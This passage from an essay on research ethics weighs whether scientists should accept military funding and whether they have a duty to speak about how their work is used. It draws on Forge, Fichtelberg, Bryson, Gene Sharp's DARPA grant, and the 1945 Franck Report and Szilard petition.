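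Forge answered by distinguishing between an object's purposes. Its primary purpose is what the designer made it to do. An assault rifle's primary purpose is to kill or injure. A soldier can also stop a fight by pointing one at someone, but only because it can kill or injure. Somebody could stand a flower in the barrel, but that use is accidental. A lorry's primary purpose is to haul goods. If a terrorist drives one into a crowd, that use is accidental too, and the designer is not responsible. Forge claims that only weapons have killing people as their primary purpose.

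The reply works for lorries and for most knowledge that outlasts its first use. Number theory has been used in military codebreaking, but nobody developed it to hurt people. Technologies closer to weapons are harder to judge. Forge counts Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, as a weapons researcher, although a radar set only detects things. Work on radar counts as weapons research if the designer builds the set to direct fighters towards bombers, but the same set could guide airliners. To classify the work, Forge needs to know what the designer intended, and people on a large project may have different aims.

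Galliott also complained that Forge "admits no shades of grey", even though teams design modern weapons and their members contribute very different amounts. Forge replied that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does. He could therefore consider a junior programmer on a missile project less blameworthy than its director and still say that neither should have joined.

### A country under attack

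It is much harder to tell J to refuse when an army is about to destroy her city. Galliott thinks people with the power and resources to reduce harm may have a duty to do so, which can include designing weapons. This argument was part of a debate about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Galliott proposed programming such weapons to call off a strike when they recognise the Red Cross symbol, or to avoid the known locations of schools and hospitals.

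Forge's case of the bridge and the hospital applies here as well. If one army's weapons use a list of hospitals to avoid, another army could use the same list to choose targets. The safeguard could still save many lives if used by an army that wanted to obey the law but sometimes made mistakes. Forge preferred a ban, and said that there would be no such weapons if everyone agreed to it. That is true, but a ban does not protect a country from an attacker that has not agreed to it.

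Forge also said that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. A review of his 2008 book, *The Responsible Scientist*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that in his system morality requires scientists not to cause harm and only encourages them to prevent it. This may explain why J is allowed to refuse, even if her neighbours suffer terribly as a result, but not why she must. By Forge's own rule, preventing harm can justify causing it, so he can forbid her to help only by insisting that she cannot know enough about what will happen to her design. That claim is weakest when the invaders are already at the border, because the harm she would prevent is near and fairly certain.

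Galliott went further and suggested that it might sometimes be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has approved and requires of him. If the public does not support the war or the technology, he thought, the politicians are responsible. But an engineer in a popular dictatorship that was invading its neighbours could defend his work with the same argument. To rule out that defence, Galliott would have to add that the cause must be just, and then designers would have to judge the cause for themselves.

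Forge's argument still allows J to help in other ways, such as working on battlefield surgery or air-raid shelters. Technology and Society's *Ethical Defense Research?* describes a 1980 newsletter article, "Defense through Decentralization", which suggested changing a country's infrastructure so that it offered aggressors less attractive targets. None of this is weapons research, but it might not be enough to stop an invasion, and the general case for national defence starts from that worry.

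### What follows for a basic research grant

Forge objects to what researchers make, whoever pays for it. He objects to an engineer designing a missile with her company's own money, but usually not to an algebraist working on an Army grant. His argument therefore does not apply to most basic research (6.1). Applied research (6.2) could aim at a malaria vaccine or a better warhead, so the researcher has to look at the project itself. With a vehicle like Carnegie Mellon's "Crusher", Forge would ask whether the designers meant it to carry weapons, even if the university had mounted none.

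A project's budget code also does not determine whether it is weapons research. Much of the early physics for the atomic bomb would have been basic research if the physicists had done it out of curiosity, but for Forge it was weapons research because they did it to find out whether a bomb was possible. Judging whether basic research can stay separate from weapons in practice also requires evidence about what military funders do with the results.

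Technology and Society's column says that many researchers refuse to work on weapons systems. The professor in the drone example did this when he took the Navy's first grant but refused the missile project. If he had known from the start that the Navy wanted his algorithm for that missile, Forge would have told him to turn down both. If he did not know, Forge gives him no reason to return the money, though Kuipers or Thurston might.

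## The case for accepting military money

Supporters of military research offer several reasons for the professor in the drone example to take the Navy's money. They say that a country needs scientists to defend it, and that an elected government should decide how. They also argue that better-informed armed forces kill fewer people by mistake, and that a defence grant can pay for work that even opponents of war would welcome.

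### National defence

If a state may defend itself, people may equip it to do so. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, applies this to inventions that change how wars are fought, such as artificial intelligence, cyber weapons, and drugs or implants that enhance soldiers. Some adversaries will develop these technologies despite the risk of unintended harm, and a government that leaves its citizens exposed fails in its duty to them. Pfaff concludes that governments must at least consider such technologies, even if they then decide that the moral harm of some outweighs the benefit.

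Governments need people who know the science to develop military technology. Crowley (2004), in *Scientists and War*, reports a talk by the historian Daniel Kevles, who said that Germany's early victories gave scientists in the democracies a new sense of social responsibility, to do whatever they could to match the fascists' technology. Unlikely recruits included Maurice Wilkins, a British physicist who had belonged to the Communist Party until 1939. His research on luminescent crystals contributed to wartime radar, as *The Third Man* recounts. In the United States, civilian scientists who had never designed a weapon produced Fido, an effective new anti-submarine device, in less than a year and a half, according to FPRI's *The Military's Role in Stimulating Science and Technology* (2010). Armies could not have replaced these people by calling up more soldiers. If citizens have any duty to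 help defend their country, it seems to weigh more heavily on those with such rare skills.

Defence also involves much more than weapons. Frisina, in *Medical Ethics in Military Biomedical Research*, a chapter of a military textbook, writes that disease and accidents have caused more than two-thirds of American combat losses. Soldiers in Vietnam were hospitalised for disease at a rate 40% lower than in Korea, and Frisina attributes much of the drop to military medical research. He thinks it would be wrong to prohibit such research, because soldiers would die of things that doctors could have prevented.

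Even so, a state's duty does not automatically become the duty of each scientist. Frisina, a retired Army officer, says that people who decline to do military medical research are no more unethical than pacifists or conscientious objectors. If that is true of work that heals soldiers, it is hard to maintain that every capable physicist has a duty to build better missiles. A duty to help is most plausible in an emergency, when few people have the necessary skill. At other times a scientist can serve her country in many ways, including civilian research.

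The main objection to the defence argument is that a government may use a weapon in an unjust war, or use it wrongly in a just war. The atomic bomb was ready only after Germany had surrendered, and the United States used it on Japan instead. Radar and Fido were ready in time for the war that justified them. The longer a project will take, the less a scientist can rely on the present enemy to justify it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". But he kept advising the government on nuclear weapons until he lost his security clearance. Kevles thinks the dangers of the Cold War forced scientists like him to accept the guilt and do the work anyway.

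Governments can also claim necessity too easily. Pfaff gives the example of pyridostigmine bromide, a drug that helps protect soldiers against nerve gas. The US military had stockpiled it since 1986 without collecting the data needed to show that it was safe for healthy people. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the military asked for permission to give it to troops without their consent, arguing in part that there was no time for testing. A scientist told that a project is urgent might ask how long the government has known about the need.

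### Democratic authority

In a democracy, voters can remove the politicians who decide on defence, but not the physicists who work on it. If a few hundred physicists could stop a weapon that parliament had approved, they would have far more power than their fellow citizens, who would share the danger if the country were left defenceless. On this view, a scientist who dislikes a weapon may vote and argue against it like anyone else, but should leave the decision to the government.

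A cruder version, known as the "guns for hire" view, holds that engineers should offer their skills to anyone who will pay, as long as the work is legal. Samuel Florman, an engineer who wrote about the ethics of his profession, came close to this view. The philosopher Deborah Johnson holds that engineers have a moral obligation to protect the safety and welfare of society. If she is right, a legal contract and a willing client are not enough to justify taking a job. The democratic argument does not support the "guns for hire" view either, because engineers who followed it would also work for a dictator.

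Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, rejects the excuse that an engineer was just doing his job. Loyalty to an employer comes from a particular contract, so more general moral duties can override it, as people already accept when they admire whistle-blowers. Courts have not accepted "following orders" as a defence for war crimes since the Nuremberg trials, and Fichtelberg sees no reason to treat an engineer's orders differently.

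He also points out that prosecutors at Nuremberg indicted Gustav Krupp, a civilian arms manufacturer, for his part in a plan to wage aggressive war. This is weaker support than it looks, because Krupp was too ill to stand trial and an American tribunal later acquitted his son of a similar charge, though it convicted the son of plunder and using slave labour. Both men also ran the company, so they had far more influence than any of its engineers.

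Just war theorists usually don't blame ordinary soldiers if their leaders start an unjust war, and an engineer might still claim the same excuse. Fichtelberg answers that engineers, unlike conscripts, choose whom they work for. An engineer can find out whether a company sells weapons to aggressive governments before she applies for a job there.

None of this refutes the more modest claim that elected governments should decide on defence. But a parliament that votes to buy a missile does not order any particular civilian to design it, and even countries with conscription often excuse conscientious objectors. If one scientist refuses, the government can hire another, though a boycott by almost everyone with the necessary skill would be much closer to a veto. Respect for democracy therefore gives a scientist a strong reason not to sabotage an approved project and some reason to trust it, but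 does not oblige her to work on it.

How far an engineer can trust democratic control of weapons depends on how much voters know. Most Americans first learned that their country had an atomic bomb when President Truman announced that it had destroyed Hiroshima. Companies that profit from weapons also influence what governments buy. Fichtelberg cites the Crusader howitzer and the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which industry lobbyists fought to save although many experts thought the country no longer needed them. American companies also sell weapons abroad, so an engineer may end up arming a government that her fellow citizens never elected.

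Supporters of military research reply that much of it is open to inspection. Frisina lists the checks on military medical research in the United States: Congress reviews the programme every year, government auditors examine it, campaigners obtain documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the military reports to the United Nations. Researchers also publish in ordinary journals. His critics fear that a vaccine against a rare germ could protect an army that meant to use the germ as a weapon, and Frisina thinks openness reassures other countries that the United States does not plan to do this. He once directed the bioethics programme at the Army's medical research command, so he knew the system well but was hardly a neutral judge of it. His list covers only medical research, where secrecy is easier to avoid than in missile design.

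*Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* adds that if civilian scientists cut their ties with the military, the same research may continue in secret, where the public has less control over it. This is a good reason to prefer an open university grant to a secret government laboratory, but not a reason to accept classified work, which is already hidden from the public.

### Bryson and the conduct of war

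Joanna Bryson has both refused and accepted military money. Between 2000 and 2002, when she was finishing her doctorate and looking for her next post, the only American funding in her branch of AI was for battlefield robotics. She took a job in England, largely because she did not believe that taking people out of warfare made the world safer.

In March 2008 the US Air Force's office for scientific research invited Bryson to apply for a grant to study cultural variation. One reason she accepted was that the grant would improve the use of agent-based models in social science, in which a computer simulates many individuals to show what happens when they interact. She found this convincing in theory, but it did not overcome what she calls her "gut-level pacifist purism". She was persuaded by the mistakes the American military had made between 2001 and 2004, which led to the deaths of many Afghans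 and Iraqis, and of some Americans. Bryson thought that planners might have avoided some of these mistakes if they had understood how differently people from another culture might behave.

A woman Bryson talked to about the offer asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb fell. Bryson answered that she published all her code, so it might already be doing that. The woman shouted that this was why she studied the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or bad. But Bryson's proposal to the Air Force was based on her own research into the evolution of language.

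This is an effective reply to someone who thinks that a harmless subject frees her from responsibility, but it does not show that the Air Force would use the work well. An army that understands a foreign culture can avoid killing a wedding party, but it can also control an occupied population more efficiently. Bryson writes that peace lasts when attackers expect to lose more than they gain. By her own reasoning, knowledge that reduces an occupier's losses could make the next invasion more tempting. Pfaff similarly worries that weapons that reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may lead leaders to resort to force before trying peaceful alternatives.

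The United States was already fighting in both countries when the Air Force approached Bryson, so her refusal would not have prevented either war. She also had good reason to expect that the work might save lives. But research on simulations takes years to reach anyone planning an operation, and her essay gives no example of a planner who used the results.

Scientists have often hoped to make war less cruel, and some of them have been badly wrong. Fritz Haber, the German chemist who led the first gas attack at Ypres in 1915, called gas "a higher form of killing". According to Kevles, American gas chemists agreed with him, and some veterans thought gas was humane because it had helped end the war sooner. Gas had caused an estimated 560,000 casualties by the end of the war.

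Knowledge of human behaviour also carries risks. The Online Ethics Center's *Military & Defense Research Subject Aid* notes that psychologists were asked to assess how enemy prisoners responded to harsh treatment, which sometimes amounted to torture. In response, the American Psychological Association strengthened the human rights provisions of its ethics code in 2010. A psychologist who joined such a programme to protect the prisoners might have found herself helping the interrogators.

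These cases don't refute Bryson, who was building neither a weapon nor an interrogation method. But they mean that a researcher who hopes to improve the military's behaviour should ask who will use her findings and whether she could find out if they were misused.

### Gene Sharp's DARPA grant

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, studied how people can bring down governments without violence, through methods such as strikes, boycotts and mass disobedience. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the science writer John Horgan calls the 1968 DARPA grant that supported this research his favourite example of well-spent Pentagon money. The grant helped Sharp write *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). His writings have reportedly inspired movements that overthrew governments in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine, though those movements had many other causes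 too.

Sharp went to prison for refusing to serve in the Korean War, much as Kuipers was prepared to do over Vietnam. But according to Scientific American's *How to Resist an Unjust Regime Nonviolently*, he later dismissed his refusal as an ineffective gesture and told conscientious objectors, "don't think you're going to save the world that way". He thought armies would go on fighting until people had another way to win conflicts. In the preface to his book, he said he had long argued that defence departments should pay for research into alternatives to violence.

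Marcie Smith, a lawyer and activist, instead sees the grant as Pentagon funding for a weapon that worked through protest. In *Change Agent*, published in Nonsite, she describes Sharp as an important Cold War defence intellectual. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, recruited him to Harvard's Center for International Affairs and helped him get the Defense Department's money. Schelling had recently become a consultant to Project Camelot, a $50 million Army study of how to predict and influence revolutions. Sharp later urged NATO's leaders to use his methods against the Soviet Union, and the institution he founded trained activists in several socialist countries.

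George Lakey, an activist Sharp had mentored, replied in Waging Nonviolence (2019) that a real Cold Warrior would have kept his weapon secret and given it to one side only. Sharp published everything, and Palestinians used his ideas against Israel, an American ally. Lakey adds that nonviolent movements also helped defeat Pinochet in Chile and apartheid in South Africa.

Lakey was Sharp's friend, but he is right about the open publication, which is the best defence of the grant. It does not show that the Pentagon was being generous, because the military could well have wanted help against communism and still paid for a book that anyone could use, including people the American government opposed. Schelling wrote in the introduction to Sharp's book that it was better to face opponents skilled in nonviolent action than opponents who used violence badly.

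More awkwardly, Smith reports that when protesters stormed the Harvard centre's offices in the late 1960s and accused its scholars of designing the Vietnam War, its leaders pointed to Sharp's peace research as proof of the centre's good character. This is close to what Thurston feared when he compared military grants to an advertising budget. Sharp's work may have done a lot of good abroad while also making his colleagues' work look better in the United States.

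One grant is also poor evidence of what military money usually buys. In 2005 a defence contractor asked Horgan for ideas to pass on to the US National Counterterrorism Center. Horgan recounts in *How George W. Bush rejected my "Sharp" idea for countering terrorism* that he offered five, including a plan to distribute Sharp's writings among people who might be drawn to terrorism. The contractor rejected that plan, the only one Horgan believed in, as "too political" and accepted the other four. Sharp's grant shows that an opponent of war can get something valuable from the Pentagon. Whether others can expect the same, for instance by asking DARPA to fund AI safety research, depends on what the agency wants at the time.

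### Accepting some projects and refusing others

Most of these people think scientists should accept some military projects and refuse others. Moreno, a bioethicist whom Horgan invited to speak to his students, is typical. He believes that the United States has a right to defend itself and that some weapons based on neuroscience could be more humane than bombs, but he wants scientists to debate these weapons openly first.

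Fichtelberg offers the most definite criteria. He argues that an engineer should avoid employers that make war more likely or arm aggressive governments. She should also refuse to work on weapons so inherently cruel, indiscriminate or treacherous that any use of them would break the rules of just war. He includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the equipment that delivers them. A hypothetical example is camouflage that lets soldiers pass as children. He allows research on protection against such weapons, though he admits that someone might use it for offensive purposes.

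Other weapons are "morally mixed", meaning that people can use them legitimately but rarely do. Landmines keep killing civilians for decades after a war, but Fichtelberg thinks they may be acceptable in the empty strip between North and South Korea. He expects an engineer to consider how people are likely to use a weapon, and not to defend it by describing its one acceptable use.

Fichtelberg's case against nuclear weapons relies on a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice stressed that nobody can contain their effects. But the court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents wars would also reject his classification.

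The professor in the drone example can apply these criteria fairly easily. They don't forbid his first grant, for the positioning algorithm. Fichtelberg would object if he knew that the Navy mainly wanted it to guide nuclear missiles. If the missile carried an ordinary warhead and the Navy meant to use it against warships, Fichtelberg would probably let him build it. He says that an engineer who designs a normal weapon is not responsible if somebody uses it against civilians. Forge would find this far too lenient, since the AK-47 was a normal rifle and has been used against civilians.

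Horgan asks his engineering students broader questions about whether the work will make the world safer or more dangerous, and whether it will prevent conflict or provoke it by starting an arms race. These questions are closer to what matters, but they are much harder to answer. An engineer can tell from a specification whether a mine will distinguish a soldier from a farmer, but not whether it will start an arms race, because that depends on what foreign governments decide to do.

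Pfaff wants governments to look beyond the battlefield too, and to ask whether someone can be held responsible when a technology kills the wrong people, whether it distributes risks fairly, how it affects the well-being of soldiers and civilians, and how it might change the society the army serves. Researchers could ask the same questions about a grant. For medical research, Frisina adds a condition that is easier to check: the work should stay open, so that weapons designers can't quietly take it over.

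One weakness of all these criteria is that the person applying them usually wants the money. Horgan admits that he opposed the Bush administration's foreign policy when he agreed to advise its counterterrorism officials. The invitation flattered him, the pay was good, and he told himself he could do no harm as long as he proposed nothing against his principles. Bryson could better judge her offer from the Air Force because she had decided years earlier which military work she would refuse.

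## Do scientists have a special duty to speak about how their work is used?

Even if a scientist chooses her projects by Fichtelberg's criteria, other people may use her results in ways she thinks wrong. In the summer of 1945, scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb disagreed about whether they should try to influence how the United States used it. Leo Szilard thought they had to speak. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller thought that building the bomb gave them no special standing to do so.

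### The dispute of summer 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a civilian group that advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists at the laboratory then set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to study the question. Its seven members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg.

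In *The Franck Report*, finished on 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that other countries already knew the basic physics and might have bombs of their own within ten years. Only an international agreement could then protect American cities, they argued, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They allowed that the United States might still bomb Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought the government should put off even the demonstration, so that the arms race would start later.

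The committee's members felt a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else knew about, but they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. Although their report was secret and had only six copies, a military censor altered it. The censor inked over one sentence and changed "million" to "thousand" where the committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket.

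The Interim Committee also had a scientific panel of four physicists, and Oppenheimer signed its advice on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, wanted the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel, according to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

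Szilard then tried to reach President Truman. His first petition, dated 3 July and quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them in the current phase of the war. In a covering letter to colleagues at other laboratories (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he explained that his case was purely moral and that he wanted scientists to put their opposition on record even if it had little chance of changing anything. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested had risked their lives and the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

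The final version, dated 17 July, asked for less. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signers included Eugene Wigner, a leading theoretical physicist, and biologists, research assistants and a technician. Apart from Szilard, only one member of Franck's committee signed.

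Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer. Nichols passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military chief, who had long disliked Szilard and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. After the war, someone drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important", apparently for retaliation, so Szilard may have underestimated the risks.

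Teller, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had refused to help with the petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought the decision belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should only press for an end to secrecy, as soon as the military situation allowed, so that the people had the facts. Thomsen's *Physics and Military Research*, a guide for ethics teachers, summarises Teller's later account in his memoirs, which was that he had agreed with Szilard until Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should defer to people with more experience of world politics. Teller's letter does not mention Oppenheimer. In it, he doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought that using the bomb in combat might help convince people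 that the next war would be fatal.

In July 1945 the public could not decide anything about the bomb because they had never heard of it. Teller's position therefore left the decision to a handful of officials, at least until the first bomb had fallen. Szilard, by contrast, thought the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because nobody else outside the government could form an opinion.

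Oppenheimer's panel also had trouble keeping to its own principle. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended on Japanese politics, and physicists knew no more about that than about treaties. If a lack of competence was a reason for Franck to keep quiet, it was equally a reason for the panel not to recommend bombing. The panel could answer that the government had asked for its opinion. The government asked again after the war, and on 17 August Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave Stimson their views on national security in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*. But if scientists may speak only when asked, officials can choose scientists who agree with them.

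### Where a duty to speak might come from

Scientists may have a duty to speak because they helped to cause the problem. *The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999) quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who compared making a discovery to having children, since whoever creates something should be concerned with the consequences. This argument applies much more strongly to Szilard, who had drafted the 1939 letter in which Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, than to the technician who signed Szilard's petition. It also doesn't show that a contributor should *speak*. Teller told Szilard that if he came to think the work was wrong, he would quit rather than protest. But by then the bomb was almost ready and one resignation would not have stopped it, so speaking was about the only thing a scientist could still do.

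In basic research it is much harder to say who caused what. Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist, gave the example of cloning. In the 1960s biologists put the nuclei of adult frog cells into eggs to find out whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo develops. The frogs that grew were clones, but this was incidental to the experiment. Wolpert concluded that scientists cannot predict how others will apply their discoveries. Rotblat thought this was out of date, because discoveries are now often applied at once, and often by the people who made them. Each is right about some research. Engineers who build a prototype for the Navy know what it is for, while a number theorist usually can't foresee how a result will be applied.

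Franck and Szilard justified speaking out mainly by what they knew. Somebody who notices that a railway bridge is about to collapse should warn people even if she had nothing to do with building it, and Franck's committee thought it had seen a similar danger. It correctly expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, while Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though spies had helped. The committee was much worse at predicting public opinion. It was certain that Americans, once they knew what the bomb could do, would support all attempts to make its use impossible. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of the bombings.

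Scientists who foresee a danger have a strong reason to speak while few other people know about it, and that reason gets weaker as the facts become public. It has little to do with who funded their work. A physicist who understands a new weapon but has always refused military money has as much reason to warn people as one who helped design it.

People also tend to listen to scientists, and someone who could prevent great harm by speaking may have a duty to try. Atiyah added that scientists belong to an international community and are well placed to take a global view. But if the duty comes from having an audience, then film stars have it too, and an unknown junior researcher hardly has it. A famous physicist also has a reason to be careful, since people may believe what she says about foreign policy because of her work in physics.

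Finally, the public pays for much of this research. Irving Lerch of the American Physical Society wrote in 2001 that society "pays the bills" and demands that scientists consider its interests, so physicists must show that they are competent and accountable. This argument applies as much to a historian with a public grant as to a rocket engineer, whether the NSF or the Navy funds the work. It supports a duty to publish results, explain them and say who paid, but not a duty to campaign against a weapon, because taxpayers may want the weapon.

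Suppose a topologist has a small 6.1 (basic research) grant from the Navy. She has contributed almost nothing to any weapon, knows of no hidden danger, and has no following outside topology. Her only clear duty comes from being paid by the public, and she can mostly satisfy it by publishing an honest paper that names her funder. Her position would change if she learned of a use that readers of her paper might not have guessed, as the professor in the drone example did when the Navy asked him to fit his algorithm to a missile. If he has a duty to tell people, it comes from that knowledge and doesn't depend on the size of his grant.

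### Bridgman's defence of scientific freedom

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, thought that talk of special responsibilities threatened science. *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (Bridgman, 1946) first presented his argument at a meeting in Boston and appeared in print in 1947. He held that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so scientists can "accept no handicaps". In his view, they need complete intellectual freedom and would lose it if society made them answer for whatever others did with their discoveries. In 1948 he told *Time* magazine, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

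Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, describes two ways the philosopher Heather Douglas has interpreted Bridgman. He may have meant that scientific knowledge is worth any harm it causes, which hardly anyone would accept, or that responsibility for consequences would hamper science so much that society would lose more than it gained. Douglas also rejects the second argument, because everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent and she sees no reason to exempt scientists. Before the first bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and it would have been absurd for them to treat that risk as someone else's responsibility.

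Jalloh defends Bridgman by reading his claim narrowly. On this reading, scientists should consider only scientific values, such as intellectual honesty, when judging whether a theory is true. Outside that task they are citizens, who can take on whatever responsibilities they like. Bridgman's life fits this reading. He volunteered for more war work in 1942, and then measured for Oppenheimer how uranium and plutonium behaved under very high pressure, which helped in designing the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a public appeal for peace in response to the hydrogen bomb.

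On Jalloh's reading, Bridgman would have objected to a rule that every physicist had to write a petition like Szilard's, but not to the petition itself. Bridgman's argument is strong against a duty to foresee and prevent all misuse, which would leave a scientist little time for science, but much weaker against a duty to tell people what one already knows, which might take little time. His objection to compulsion still has force, because if a university or funder enforced a duty to speak, somebody would have to decide whether each scientist had said enough, and perhaps whether she had said the right thing.

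### Speaking outside one's field

Oppenheimer (1948) gave a fuller version of his wartime objection in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, the lecture in which he said that physicists had "known sin". He did not deny that scientists should take some responsibility for the fruits of their work, but thought that this had always been ineffective and would remain so. At worst, he thought, it gave scientists an excuse to intrude into subjects they knew nothing about and had no patience to learn. He said a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science".

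He also explained why skill in physics does not carry over to politics. Physicists make mistakes, but they can test their claims, and another physicist will often correct an error in the next issue of a journal. Nobody can run an experiment on how to secure a lasting peace, so a mistaken idea may go undetected for years. A physicist who is used to prompt correction could easily become overconfident about politics.

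One reply is that technical and political questions often come together. In the 1980s the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised President Reagan's missile shield in a *Physics Today* article that was more about policy than science. As Thomsen recounts, a reader's letter raised the question of whether a physicist should take part in such a debate at all. Panofsky answered that physicists must sometimes put the science in the context of public policy. Stating only how powerful a laser was would not have helped many voters decide whether to pay for a shield. Scientists can also reduce the risk of misleading people by saying which of their claims rest on their expertise, as Franck's committee did when it said it had no authority on national policy.

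Another worry is that scientists who take sides will lose the public's trust. Bridgman feared something similar, but for a different reason. In March 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the coming nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll. If the ocean exploded, he said, it "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He worried more that the ocean would not explode, but the public would later learn that scientists had relied on a weak argument that it wouldn't. People might then turn against science in general and suppress its freedom.

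The scientists in Bridgman's example would lose trust by failing to deal with a danger in their own field. Atiyah also feared a loss of trust, and concluded that scientists should take responsibility before governments imposed harmful restrictions or cut off their money. Bettridge and colleagues, who propose an oath for graduate students, blame much of the public's mistrust on scientists' reluctance to engage with people. Surveys that find mistrust do not show that this reluctance causes it, and scientists who become known as partisans may well lose trust too. Scientists who want to keep the public's trust therefore have good reason to warn people about technical dangers, but also reason to be cautious about campaigning on other issues.

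### Rotblat's oath

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project during the war and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, proposed that scientists accept responsibility for their work by taking a pledge when they graduate, much as doctors take the Hippocratic oath. He recommended wording from the American student branch of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists that works to reduce the danger of war. Graduates promise to work for a better world, to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

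Rotblat thought nobody could keep this pledge and make a career in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He conceded that it would hardly be binding, as Times Higher Education reported in 1999, but he hoped it would make young scientists think hard before committing to harmful research. He also wanted universities to teach ethics, and national academies to set up committees to examine the long-term dangers of proposed research.

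Wolpert replied that under the pledge no scientist could ever work for the army or the defence industry. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for their lofty principles if they had refused to build the bomb and Germany had then built one and won the war. The pledge is less strict than he suggested, since an army doctor who works on malaria intends no harm. But it is vague. Two engineers could both sign it in good conscience and still disagree about whether an air-defence missile is intended to protect a city or to kill a pilot.

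The American Association for the Advancement of Science counted sixteen oaths proposed for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. At a meeting it held in 2000, participants objected that an oath might make scientists look good without changing what they did, and that opponents of a controversial field, such as stem-cell research, might use it to shut the field down. They also objected that some scientists would refuse on principle to swear any oath, that the profession would never agree on the wording, and that creating knowledge is separate from using it. The group recommended tolerance towards people developing oaths, but concluded that an oath posed "very serious risks for the scientific community".

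These objections cannot all apply to the same oath, because an oath that changes nobody's behaviour can hardly suppress research. The risk of suppression depends on who enforces the oath. A voluntary promise at a graduation ceremony gives nobody the power to stop an experiment, whereas Rotblat's review committees might have had that power. A purely voluntary oath has a different problem. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, Nigel Albery, who supported another oath, said the most important issue was what would happen to scientists who kept their oath and lost their jobs.

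Rotblat's pledge also does not require anyone to speak. A chemist could keep it by refusing to work on nerve gas, without ever telling anyone. The code in Peace Magazine's *The ethics of science and scholarship* is more demanding. It asks scientists to try to judge the possible consequences of their research and to make those judgments known, while acknowledging that this is always difficult and sometimes impossible.

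### Informing, arguing for a policy and promoting civilian uses

People who disagree about a duty to speak often have different kinds of speech in mind. A scientist can tell the public what a technology does, argue that the government should limit or ban it, or encourage people to use it for something peaceful.

The strongest case is for a duty to inform the public, which even opponents of a wider duty accept. Teller wanted the facts about the bomb to come out. Wolpert thought scientists' only responsibility beyond those of other citizens was to make their work and its possible applications public. Oppenheimer said that scientists were responsible, at least collectively, for communicating the truths they had found.

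Secrecy makes this duty hard to carry out. In 1945, Franck and Szilard both sent secret documents to the government and told the public nothing. The first page of Franck's carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime. Paldy (2015), in *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*, suggests that professional societies and international organisations should protect scientists who report possible violations of international law. This could help someone who discovers an illegal biological weapons programme, but it would not have helped Szilard, because no treaty banned the atomic bomb.

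A duty to argue for a particular policy is harder to establish, because it requires political judgment as well as technical knowledge. That duty was strongest in July 1945, when secrecy kept everyone else out of the discussion. A month later any citizen could argue about the bomb, and physicists no longer had to do it on everyone's behalf. Under the American Physical Society's current ethics guidelines, investigators have an obligation to weigh the benefits of their research to society against its costs and risks, but they can do this in private. The society only encourages its members to contribute to public debate.

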